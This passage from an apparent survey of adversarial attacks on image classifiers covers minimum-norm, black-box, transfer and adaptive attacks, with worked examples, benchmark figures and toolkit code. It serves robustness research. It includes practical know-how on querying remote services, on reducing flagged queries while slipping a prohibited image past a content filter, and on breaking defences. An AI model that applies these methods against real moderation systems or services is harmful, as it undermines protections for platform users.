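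The Brendel-Bethge attack approaches from the other side. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as a test image of another class, and bisects the line between that image and the original to find the boundary. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, then solve a small optimisation problem at every step. They look for the move that brings the image closest to the original, while staying

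- on the linearised boundary,
- within the pixel range, and
- within a set distance of the current image, where the linear approximation should still hold.

They argue that the search should start far away because gradients are most likely to be informative near the boundary, whereas a search that begins at the original image may start where the gradient is close to zero. The results fit this. On an MNIST model that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples, their attack's median L2 perturbation was 1.15, against 3.24 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 model, the two medians were almost equal, at 0.72 and 0.75.

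### Sparse attacks

The best perturbation of the three-pixel image depends on the norm:

| Norm | Smallest size, ignoring the range | Smallest valid size | Change to x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.027 | 0.037 | −0.037, +0.037, +0.020 |
| L2 | 0.0415 | 0.0531 | −0.044, +0.022, +0.020 |
| L1 | 0.0475 | 0.075 | −0.055, 0, +0.020 |
| L0 | 1 pixel | 1 pixel | −0.095, 0, 0 |

Under L0, pixel x₃ has the largest gradient entry, but changing it alone can't make the attack succeed because that lowers the margin by at most 0.08. Changing either x₁ or x₂ alone is enough.

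Gradient descent can't minimize L0 distance directly. L0 counts the changed pixels, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined, as with the predicted label. Carlini and Wagner instead ran their L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that mattered least, until the attack could no longer succeed by changing the remaining pixels.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation:

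Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 of a pixel value, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09. The approximation pulls small changes towards zero and hardly affects large ones. Its pull is strongest at a change of about 0.018, where it is nearly 300 times as strong as at 0.3.

The attack minimises this approximate count, divided by the number of pixel values, plus a loss that is zero when the model is wrong and at least 1 when it is right. There is no need to tune a weight between the two terms, because the scaled count can never exceed the loss for a correct classification.

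Gradient descent leaves many changes close to zero, and L0 counts each of them the same as a large change. After each step, σ-zero therefore sets any change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises while the model is wrong, to make the perturbation sparser, and falls while the model is right.

In tests on 18 models, σ-zero found smaller perturbations than the competing sparse attacks. It also ranks first for L0 in AttackBench, a comparison by some of the researchers who developed σ-zero. σ-zero counts each of a pixel's three colour values separately, so a result of 10 could mean 4 to 10 changed pixels by Carlini and Wagner's count.

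L1 has a usable gradient, but the pixel range matters more than under the other norms. A common L1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, and without the range limit the best step would change a single pixel value by 12, although it can move by at most 1. Croce and Hein (2021) show in *Mind the Box* that the best valid step moves pixel values to the limit of their range one at a time, starting with the largest gradient, until the budget runs out. A value can move by about 0.5 on average, so for random images this step changes somewhat more than 24 of the 3,072 values.

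Their L1 version of APGD also projects onto the budget and the pixel range together. Take a budget of 0.08 on the three-pixel model, and suppose a step has lowered x₁ and raised x₃ by 0.08 each:

| Method | Change to x₁ | Change to x₃ | Total | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| project onto the budget, then clip | −0.04 | +0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| project onto both together | −0.06 | +0.02 | 0.08 | −0.01 |

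The approximate method reduces each change by 0.04 and then loses another 0.02 to clipping, so a quarter of the budget goes unused and the attack fails. With the exact projection, which accounts for clipping, the attack succeeds. Croce and Hein prove that the approximate method never ends further from the original than the exact one and usually ends closer, so an attack that uses it cannot reach part of the permitted region. The exact projection takes essentially the same time to compute.

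Changing only 24 values per step would make slow progress in 100 iterations, so the attack starts by changing a fifth of all the values at each step. It later sets this number based on how many values the best perturbation so far has changed. A second variant uses a budget of 3ε and then 2ε for the first 60% of its iterations, and ε for the rest. This variant is still a fixed-budget attack, unlike σ-zero.

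### The cost of a step

A step doesn't cost the same in every attack:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1 | one per class | |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1 | 1 | a new run for each weight |
| DDN, FMN, σ-zero | 1 | 1 | |
| FAB, targeted | 2 | 1 | two projections |
| FAB, untargeted | 2 | one per class | two projections |
| Brendel-Bethge | 1 | 1 | an optimisation problem |

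FAB's second forward pass checks whether the new image fools the model. The figure for its untargeted version applies to the Torchattacks code, which runs a separate backward pass for each class, or 10 per step on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. Cinà and colleagues found versions of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack that use two backward passes when one would be enough, because they compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them instead of subtracting the logits first.

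The table gives the untargeted L2 results that Pintor and colleagues measured on Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model. A query is one forward pass, and the query column gives the number of queries each attack needed to come within 10% of its result after 1,000 queries.

| Attack | Median size, tuned per image | Median size, same settings for all | Queries | Milliseconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
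| FAB | 0.66 | 0.77 | 18 | 84 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.67 | 0.86 | 67 | 26 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 0.63 | 0.86 | 22 | 27 |
| DDN | 0.64 | 0.66 | 13 | 24 |
| FMN | 0.61 | 0.67 | 28 | 25 |

With careful tuning, the five attacks differ by about 10%. Most people run them with the same settings for every image, which makes DDN and FMN slightly worse and the Carlini-Wagner and Brendel-Bethge attacks much worse. Although these results come from FMN's developers, DDN performed as well as FMN under L2. FMN's clearest advantage was under L1.

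### From distances to a robustness curve

A minimum-norm attack returns one distance per image. The distance is zero if the model misclassified the original, and infinite if the attack found no adversarial example. Robust accuracy at any perturbation budget ε is the share of images whose distance is greater than ε, because a perturbation that fits within one budget also fits within every larger one.

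Suppose an L∞ attack on five images finds distances of 0, 2, 5 and 9 grey levels and fails on the fifth image:

| ε | 0 | 2/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 9/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The median distance, 5 levels, is where the curve drops below 50%. The area under the curve up to a chosen limit equals the average distance, with any distance above the limit counted as the limit. With a limit of 10 levels, the area is (0 + 2 + 5 + 9 + 10)/5 = 5.2. AttackBench scores attacks by this area, and a smaller area means a stronger attack.

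A fixed-budget attack gives one point on the curve per run. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, with 100 restarts for each attack, PGD took 31,900 seconds to cover five budgets, while FAB took 12,093 seconds to produce the whole curve. PGD could save some of that time by skipping images it had already fooled at a smaller budget. Cinà and colleagues use fixed-budget attacks to search for the smallest ε that works for each image, and APGD run this way often matches attacks designed to find the smallest perturbation.

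Some software discards distances needed for the curve. FAB in Torchattacks returns the original image if the perturbation it finds exceeds a maximum size, which is 8/255 (about 0.031) by default. The default stays the same when the user switches to L2. The median L2 distance for Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model is about 0.6, so on a model like that the attack would find adversarial examples for most images and discard nearly all of them.

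## Attacks that work without the target model's gradients

Apart from Square Attack, every attack described so far needs the model's weights, or at least software that can backpropagate through the model. An attacker who reaches a model through a web service sees only its outputs. If these include scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient or search at random for changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. If the outputs are only labels, the attacker can search along the decision boundary. An attacker who can't query the model at all has to attack a surrogate and hope that the resulting image also fools the target.

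### Estimating the gradient from scores

The most direct substitute for backpropagation is to change one pixel value at a time and see how the loss responds. The central difference

ĝᵢ = (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

estimates entry i of the input gradient. Here L is the loss, h is a small number, and eᵢ is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. The error is proportional to h², so it is tiny when h is small.

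The problem is the number of queries. Each entry of the gradient takes two, and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes 301,056. Ten steps of PGD would take about three million. Backpropagation computes the same gradient with one forward and one backward pass.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made this approach practical by estimating only part of the gradient at each iteration. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. The attack minimises a version of the Carlini-Wagner objective. At each iteration it picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates their gradient entries with 256 queries, and updates only those values.

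The Carlini-Wagner objective needs logits, but a service that returns scores usually returns probabilities. ZOO therefore uses the logarithms of the probabilities. Softmax divides each class's exponentiated logit by the same total, which cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, so ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ. In the first section's example, ln 0.66 − ln 0.24 is about 1.0, the gap between the cat and dog logits. Unless the service rounds its probabilities heavily, the attacker can recover the same margin a white-box attacker would see.

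For large images, ZOO also optimises a smaller perturbation, of 32 × 32 pixels, and enlarges it to the size of the image. For the ImageNet model Inception-v3, this cuts the number of values to optimise from 268,203 to 3,072. With a limit of 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, the attack fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 images. The average L2 perturbation was 1.20, about three times that of the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, which succeeded on every image.

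A small search space can also exclude every adversarial example. For one photograph of a bagel, even an untargeted attack failed when the perturbation was limited to 32 × 32. Chen, Zhang and colleagues then tried to get the photograph classified as a "grand piano", increasing the perturbation's resolution to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128 during the attack. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual increase, it failed.

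### Random directions instead of single pixels

Changing all the pixels at once, in a random direction, gives some information about every entry of the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimate the gradient as

ĝ = (1/2nσ) · Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Each of the n directions uᵢ is a vector of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets how far the attack moves along it. To first order, the difference in brackets is 2σ times the slope of the loss along uᵢ. Each term is therefore uᵢ weighted by that slope, and the average over many directions approaches the true gradient.

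The three-pixel model, whose margin has the gradient (2, −1, −4), shows how the errors cancel:

| Direction | Slope along it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, −1) | 5.5 | (5.5, 2.75, −5.5) |
| (−0.5, −1.5, −0.5) | 2.5 | (−1.25, −3.75, −1.25) |
| average | | (2.1, −0.5, −3.4) |

The first direction alone gives the wrong sign for the second pixel. The average of the two has all three signs right, and it took four queries instead of six.

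On a real image the estimate is far rougher. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per gradient, which sample 25 directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions. The cosine of the angle between such an estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, so the two are almost perpendicular. An L2 step along the estimate raises the loss by only about 1% as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient. The attack works because it takes hundreds of these steps, each needing only 50 queries. It uses the estimates in ordinary PGD, taking only their signs under L∞.

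Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05, about 13 grey levels, and a random target class for each image. They gave the attacker progressively less information. The last column gives the cost at the price they quote for one commercial image classifier, $2.40 per 1,000 queries.

| What the model returns | Success rate | Median queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
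| top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

When the attacker sees only the top class and its probability, an attack that starts from the original image can't measure its progress towards the target class. The attack therefore starts from a photograph of the target class. It shrinks an L∞ box around the original image as far as it can without losing the target label, then raises the target's probability so that the box can shrink further, and repeats these two steps.

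*NATTACK* (2019) reports that NES performs unevenly across networks, probably because the estimate is unstable when the network's output doesn't change smoothly. Random components in the model are another obstacle, since they can alter the score more than the attacker's small change to the image does.

Both methods also assume that the model accepts pixel values of any precision. ZOO uses h = 0.0001, about a fortieth of a grey level, and NES uses σ = 0.001, about a quarter of one. Converting the images to 8-bit files would erase ZOO's changes and most of NES's, so an attacker who has to upload files needs larger changes and gets less accurate gradient estimates.

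### Square Attack

Random search doesn't estimate gradients. It tries a random change to the image, keeps it if the loss improves and discards it otherwise, using one query per try. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) showed that random search can need far fewer queries than gradient estimation if it proposes the right kind of change.

Under L∞, their attack works as follows:

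1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift every colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, pick a sign at random and set the shift to +ε or −ε throughout the square.
3. Clip to the pixel range and query the model. Keep the change if it lowers the margin.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the label changes or the queries run out.

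Every pixel value is therefore at one end of its allowed interval, as in the best L∞ perturbation against a linear model. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a 224 × 224 image, they start at 50 pixels a side, fall to 35 after 10 of 10,000 iterations and end at 3.

Squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small filters across the image. A filter's output can change most when every pixel in its window changes, and for a given number of pixels, a square contains the most complete windows. To test this reasoning, Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the shape of the changes while attacking ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05:

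| Changed pixels | Signs | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| scattered | independent | 401 | 48 |
| scattered | one per colour channel | 339 | 53 |
| square | independent | 153 | 15 |
| square | one per colour channel | 73 | 11 |

All four versions succeeded on every image. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average number of queries from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26. Against another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the images. These attacks are untargeted, which makes them much easier than the targeted ones in the NES experiments.

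For comparison, an attack called Bandits, which estimates gradients, needed 727 queries on average against ResNet-50 and failed on 1.4% of images.

Averages like these cover only successful attacks, so an attack can have a lower average number of queries because it fails on the difficult images. Under L2 on ResNet-50, another attack, SimBA, averaged 582 queries and Square Attack averaged 616, but SimBA failed on 12.7% of images and Square Attack on 0.7%. On the images where SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 287 queries and SimBA 563.

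With enough queries, random search can match white-box attacks on robust models. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed Square Attack 50 runs of 20,000 queries per image on two MNIST models trained to resist L∞ attacks. It came within 0.12 points of the best known white-box result on one model and beat it by 0.75 points on the other. Using up to a million queries per image is reasonable for someone testing their own model, but not for an outsider. Square Attack does much better than gradient attacks on some models, which the next section covers.

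### Walking along the decision boundary

For models that return only a label, Ilyas and colleagues computed a score from the labels. They added slight random noise to 50 copies of the image and counted how many still got the target label. This count works as a score because an image deep inside the target region keeps the label on more copies than one near its edge. Each score takes 50 queries and each gradient estimate needs 50 scores, so a single step takes 2,500 queries. This is why the label-only attack in the table needed 2.7 million queries.

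A label is most informative near the decision boundary. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves towards the original, the opposite direction from PGD, while staying misclassified. The starting image can be random noise or, in a targeted attack, any image that the model puts in the target class.

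Each step has two parts, whose sizes are fractions a and b of the current distance d from the original:

1. Move a distance of about a·d in a random direction, then adjust the image so that its distance from the original is still d. Ask the model for a label.
2. If the image is still misclassified, move it a distance of b·d towards the original and ask again. Keep the result only if it is misclassified too.

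The attack adjusts both fractions as it runs, a for the sideways moves and b for the inward moves. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways move, about half of those moves should stay on the misclassified side. A much lower share means the moves are too long for the boundary's curvature, so the attack reduces a. It also reduces b when too many inward moves fail. As the image gets closer to the original, b has to shrink, and the attack has converged when b approaches zero.

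Given enough queries, the Boundary Attack produces results comparable to those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, its median L2 perturbation was about 15% larger than DeepFool's and a third smaller than that of the Carlini-Wagner attack with default settings. However, each rejected move rules out only one random direction, and the attack keeps no record of it.

### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejected moves too. If half of the random moves from a point on the boundary end up misclassified, the two halves together show which way the boundary faces. HopSkipJump repeats three operations, starting from a misclassified image x̃ and an original x:

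1. **Bisection.** Test the midpoint between x̃ and x, keep the half of the line that contains the change of label, and repeat. This gives a misclassified image xₜ very close to the boundary.
2. **Direction.** Query B images xₜ + r·u_b, where each u_b is a random direction of length 1 and r is a small radius. Let φ_b be +1 if the model misclassifies the image and −1 if it doesn't, and let φ̄ be the average of these values. The estimated direction into the misclassified region is v = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φ_b − φ̄) u_b.
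3. **Step.** Move from xₜ along v by ‖xₜ − x‖₂/√t, where t is the number of the round. Halve the step until the model misclassifies the result, which becomes the new x̃.

The attack subtracts φ̄ because bisection never ends exactly on the boundary. Without the subtraction, if 70 of 100 test images were misclassified, the surplus of misclassified images would add random noise to v. For L∞, the attack uses the sign of v, as PGD uses the sign of the gradient.

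On the three-pixel model, suppose the attack starts from (0.20, 0.60, 1.00), which the model misclassifies and which is 0.50 away from the original. Bisection tests the points 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the way from the original to this image. The first two are misclassified and the third is not, so the boundary lies between 12.5% and 25%. The search converges to 17.6%, at a distance of 0.088. If the direction estimate is accurate, the step leads to (0.41, 0.29, 1.00) after clipping, and a second bisection reduces the distance to 0.070. The smallest possible distance is 0.053.

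*PopSkipJump* (2021) restates the settings. Round t uses 100√t test images, so the estimates become more accurate as the attack gets closer. On a 224 × 224 image, bisection takes about 26 queries. A budget of 1,000 queries therefore allows about five rounds, and 20,000 allows about forty.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the two label-only attacks on ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet images. The table gives the median L2 distance from the original:

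| Queries | Boundary, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 9.8 | 87.5 | 72.0 |
| 5,000 | 32.0 | 2.3 | 82.9 | 38.8 |
| 20,000 | 2.7 | 0.84 | 40.9 | 11.0 |

Untargeted HopSkipJump reached a median L∞ distance of 0.057 after 1,000 queries, below the common ImageNet budget of 16/255 (about 0.063). The Boundary Attack was still at 0.234 after 5,000 queries.

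Targeted attacks still require many queries. They start from an arbitrary photograph of the target class, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suspect that a poor starting photograph can trap the search far from the original image. They also report that HopSkipJump matches white-box attacks on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but they compare their untargeted attack with targeted white-box attacks, which are harder to carry out.

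*ADBA* (2024) saves queries by testing two directions at the same approximate distance, instead of locating the boundary accurately along each. If only one of the two images is misclassified, its direction is better. The attack beat four earlier label-only methods on six ImageNet models. *PopSkipJump* addresses models with random outputs. Ordinary bisection is fragile on these models because one misleading answer sends it into the wrong half of the line.

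### Running these attacks from a toolkit

In ART, HopSkipJump needs only a wrapped prediction function:

```python
wrapped = BlackBoxClassifier(predict, input_shape=(3, 224, 224),
                             nb_classes=1000, clip_values=(0, 1))
attack = HopSkipJump(wrapped, targeted=False)
altered = attack.generate(x=images)
```

The function `predict` can send each image to a remote service. According to the documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), its evasion attacks share a common interface, so switching attacks mostly means changing the second line. Square Attack is one of the five attacks that ART's version of AutoAttack runs by default.

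Foolbox includes the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, and calls to them have the same form as the PGD call in the second section. To find a starting image for an untargeted attack, Foolbox by default blends the original with random noise and increases the share of noise until the label changes. If the label never changes, the attack cannot start, and this failure is weak evidence of how robust the model is.

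### Rate limits, detection and flagged queries

Queries to a remote service can be slow, expensive or risky. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright cite a limit of 1,800 requests per minute on Google's image service in 2019. At that rate, 20,000 queries take 11 minutes, and the 2.7 million queries that the label-only NES attack needs take 25 hours.

They also point out that a service could treat a burst of similar images as fraud and block the sender. Their own attack would be an obvious target because it sends hundreds of near-copies of one image in each round. With their settings for a 224 × 224 image, a point at a distance of 10 from the original gets a test radius of about 0.00007, spread over 150,528 values, so the test images would nearly all be identical when saved as 8-bit files. An attacker who has to upload files must use a larger radius, which makes the images easier to tell apart but the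 direction estimate less accurate.

Counting queries also gives them all equal weight. Debenedetti and colleagues argued in 2023 that this is wrong for systems that exist to catch bad content, because a query that the system flags may get the account suspended. If someone uses HopSkipJump to get a prohibited image past a filter, the original is on the flagged side of the boundary, and so are about half of the test images in each round. An attack that needs 20,000 queries would therefore trigger the filter roughly 10,000 times.

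The attacker can have fewer queries flagged by making more queries overall. Bisection locates the boundary to within a thousandth of a line's length in 10 queries, perhaps five of them flagged. Moving in from the permitted side in steps of a thousandth takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. Which method is better for the attacker depends on how the service punishes flagged images, which total query counts don't measure.

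### Transfer from a surrogate

A white-box attack on a surrogate can fool the target because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues mention one possible explanation, that networks generalise well and behave almost linearly in the features they extract. If so, models that learn the same task from similar data will tend to respond to similar changes.

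The linear approximation behind FGSM shows how little agreement is enough. Suppose that all of the target's gradient entries have the same size a, and the surrogate's gradient has the right sign for a share q of them. An FGSM step on the surrogate then raises the target's loss by

εa · 150,528 · (2q − 1)

for a 224 × 224 image. If q is only 51%, the gain is about 3,000εa. Random signs typically change the loss by √150,528 · εa, or about 390εa. A surrogate whose signs are barely better than chance therefore gives a perturbation nearly eight times as effective as noise.

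The size of the error on the surrogate matters too. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary is probably somewhere else. The Carlini-Wagner attack's confidence setting, κ, makes it continue further. Even so, transfer did badly in Chen, Zhang and colleagues' comparison with ZOO on CIFAR-10. They trained a surrogate with the same architecture as the target, starting from 150 images:

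| Attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the surrogate, ε = 0.4 | 76.1% | 11.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner on the surrogate, κ = 20 | 25.3% | 5.3% |
| ZOO on the target | 100% | 96.8% |

FGSM's higher success rates are due in large part to its very large perturbation budget. The surrogate was also weak because it was trained on so few images, so these figures understate the success rates an attacker could achieve with a good pretrained model.

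### Making examples transfer better

An attack that overfits to the surrogate model exploits features that other models don't share. Most improvements to transfer attacks are designed to prevent this.

Momentum averages the gradient over the steps of the attack. The momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, updates a running direction v and steps along its sign:

v ← μv + g/‖g‖₁

x′ ← project(x′ + α · sign(v))

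The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier direction remains. Gradient components that fluctuate between steps tend to cancel, while persistent ones add up and are more likely to affect other models.

Input transformations have a similar effect by changing the image before each gradient calculation. The diverse inputs method (DIM) randomly resizes the image and pads it back to a fixed size. A perturbation that still works after these changes depends less on exactly how the surrogate processes each pixel. Other methods shift, scale, mask or rotate parts of the image, and many average the gradient over several transformed copies.

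An ensemble attack targets several surrogate models at once by averaging their probabilities, logits or losses. The resulting adversarial example has to exploit weaknesses that the surrogates share, so a new model is more likely to have them too.

Attackers can also combine surrogates with queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright describe a variant of the Boundary Attack that favours random moves in the direction of a surrogate's gradient. This variant needs far fewer queries than the original if the surrogate resembles the target.

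### The 2026 transfer benchmark

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark that sorts more than a hundred transfer attacks into six categories and tests them under common settings. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-like images of 224 × 224 pixels. The attacks use ResNet-50 as the surrogate unless they require a different one. The L∞ budget is 16/255, and attacks run for 10 steps if untargeted and 300 if targeted.

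The targets are seven other undefended models (three convolutional networks and four vision transformers) and five defences. One defence is a model trained on adversarial examples, another averages its predictions over noisy copies of the image, and the other three try to clean the image before classification.

The benchmark's own averages include the surrogate, on which success isn't transfer. The table leaves it out of the averages:

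| Attack | Main idea | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Seven undefended models | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step | 49.2% | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| BIM | ten steps | 99.6% | 19.6% | 24.6% |
| MI-FGSM | momentum | 99.9% | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | momentum and gradients from nearby points | 99.6% | 54.6% | 40.8% |
| MEF | search for a flat region of high loss | 99.3% | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| DIM | momentum, resizing and padding | 98.7% | 50.9% | 38.1% |
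| DRA | fine-tuned surrogate | 94.3% | 88.2% | 82.3% |
| OPS | many transformations and random perturbations | 99.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% |

BIM overfits to the surrogate, fooling it twice as often as FGSM does but fooling the other models less often. Adversarial examples in flat regions of the surrogate's loss transfer better because broad plateaus in two models' losses are more likely to overlap than narrow peaks are.

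Equal averaging over four convolutional surrogates, instead of using one, raised the success rate on the four transformers from 22.8% to 54.4%. Wang and colleagues conclude that ensembles with adaptive weights or gradient corrections beat equal averaging, but their figures hardly support this, because only one of the four methods they cite had a higher overall average, at 67.1% against 66.8%.

The figures for the defences also need care, because the benchmark counts every altered image that a model misclassifies, apparently including images it would have misclassified anyway. Against the adversarially trained model, most of the gradient-based attacks scored between 39.7% and 42%, whether they were weak or strong elsewhere, so ordinary errors probably explain much of those scores. DRA's 70.8% against the same model is more likely to reflect real transfer.

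Targeted transfer is harder. L2T, which learns which transformations to combine as it runs, did best among the transformation attacks, producing the chosen label on 77.6% of images, averaged over the seven undefended models. Unlike L2T, Everywhere Attack was designed for targeted attacks, and Wang and colleagues call it the state of the art for them, but it reached only 54.0%. Both scored 0.2% against the adversarially trained model.

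In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues mainly criticize how papers choose their comparisons. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM, 10 had a lower average success rate than it. Wang and colleagues attribute results like these to papers that left out strong earlier methods. They also found papers that compared a new input transformation with attacks that use no transformations, which makes almost any transformation look good.

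They recommend comparing attacks within a category and reporting how much computation each one needs, because many recent methods compute gradients on numerous copies of the image at every step. They also advise using the newer pretrained ResNet weights, which are more robust than the old ones, and saving altered images as PNG or JPG files before testing them on the target model. Several studies did not save the images first and tested them with fractional pixel values.

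## When gradients mislead the attack and how attacks are adapted

Square Attack uses no gradients, yet on some models it finds adversarial examples that PGD and APGD miss. These gradient-based attacks fail because the models' gradients are zero, random or misleading, a problem called gradient masking. A tester who finds the cause can usually repair the attack. An attack redesigned for a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

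### Steps without a usable derivative

Many defences process the image before it reaches the network, for example by compressing it as a JPEG or rounding its pixel values. Rounding is a step function, so its derivative is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. By the chain rule, the whole input gradient is therefore zero, whatever the network computes.

The usual fix is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). On the forward pass, the attack runs the real defence, including the rounding. On the backward pass, it treats the rounding as if it returned its input unchanged, so that step's derivative is 1. This works well when a step's output stays close to its input, as with compression. For other steps, the attacker can use the derivative of a smooth function that behaves similarly.

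Suppose a defender adds a step to the three-pixel model that rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.05. The true gradient is now zero, and ordinary PGD never moves. With BPDA, the attack uses the model's own gradient, and steps of 0.01 go as follows:

| Step | Image | After rounding | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.50, 0.20, 0.98 | 0.50, 0.20, 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.49, 0.21, 0.99 | 0.50, 0.20, 1.00 | 0.11 |
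| 2 | 0.48, 0.22, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.20, 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.47, 0.23, 1.00 | 0.45, 0.25, 1.00 | −0.04 |

The label changes at a budget of 0.03. Without the rounding, the smallest budget that worked was 0.037, so the defence stops ordinary PGD completely but makes the model easier to fool.

### Averaging over randomness

A defence that shifts or resizes the image at random gives a different gradient on every run. Expectation over transformation (EoT) makes the attack maximise the average loss over the random transformations t:

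maximise E_t[loss(t(x + δ), y)] over δ

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attack draws n transformations and computes

g ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ loss(tᵢ(x′), y)

where x′ is the current image. Averaging n draws divides the noise by √n. If a gradient entry has a true value of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, one draw has the right sign 58% of the time, and the average of 100 draws has it 98% of the time.

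The same method helps against models that aren't random but have a very rough loss surface. The attack averages the gradients at many randomly shifted copies of the image, which smooths out the small bumps and leaves the overall slope.

### Changing the loss and including the detector

Two other kinds of gradient masking call for a different objective. When large logits make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, the attack can use a loss based on the logits instead. A search can also get stuck in a flat region where the loss is usable but gives no direction. This has no standard fix, so the attacker has to find an objective that leads the search around the region.

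Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack on the classifier alone may then produce images that fool the classifier and set off the detector. If the detector computes a score d(x′) and rejects any image that scores above T, the attacker can minimise

max(margin, 0) + λ · max(d(x′) − T, 0)

This is the Carlini-Wagner penalty plus a second term weighted by λ. The sum reaches zero only when the image is at or past the decision boundary and the detector accepts it.

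If an attacker leaves out any part of a defence, such as a detector or a compression step, a white-box attack becomes a transfer attack that uses a surrogate model. The defence may still be easy to break even if this attack fails.

### Defences broken in batches

Published attacks have often broken many defences at once. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) recounts successful attacks on ten detection methods in 2017, eight defences in 2018, thirteen in 2020 and nine in 2022. In total, later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

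Athalye, Carlini and Wagner carried out the 2018 attacks and showed that gradient masking, which they called obfuscated gradients, was a common cause of false claims of robustness. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, puts the number of these attacks at seven. Tramèr and colleagues broke the thirteen defences in 2020. Those defences had appeared after guidelines for avoiding such mistakes were published, so the guidelines were evidently not enough.

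Talluri describes two further cases from 2025. The first involves diffusion-based purification, which uses an image-generating model to remove the perturbation. Earlier tests had used faulty gradients and a single random run per image. With correct gradients and proper sampling, the defence failed, even when it took a majority vote over several runs. The second involves TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, which can mask gradients under certain training settings.

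### Six indicators of a failed attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, tried to replace advice with automatic checks. Each of their six indicators looks for one known failure and has a matching repair:

| Indicator | Condition | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the input gradient is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | the loss at 100 random points close to the image differs by an average of 10% or more | EoT |
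| Silent success | an earlier image fooled the model but the final one doesn't | return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | the altered image fools the surrogate but not the defended model | attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even with no budget | change the loss |

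The tester first checks the gradients and the stability of the loss on ten images, because a full run is pointless if either test fails. The next three indicators come from the full run. If the attack still fails without triggering any of them, the tester removes the perturbation budget and reruns the attack on ten images. Without a budget, an adversarial example always exists, since the attacker could swap in a photograph of another class, so any failure must be due to the search.

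The 10% threshold easily separates the two models with unstable losses, where the loss varied by 41% and by the maximum possible 100%, from the others, where it varied by about 3% at most. The paper is less clear about what counts as "close". It describes the points as lying within an L2 distance of 0.001, but its pseudocode varies each pixel value separately over an interval of width 0.001, which gives a typical distance of 0.016 on a CIFAR-10 image.

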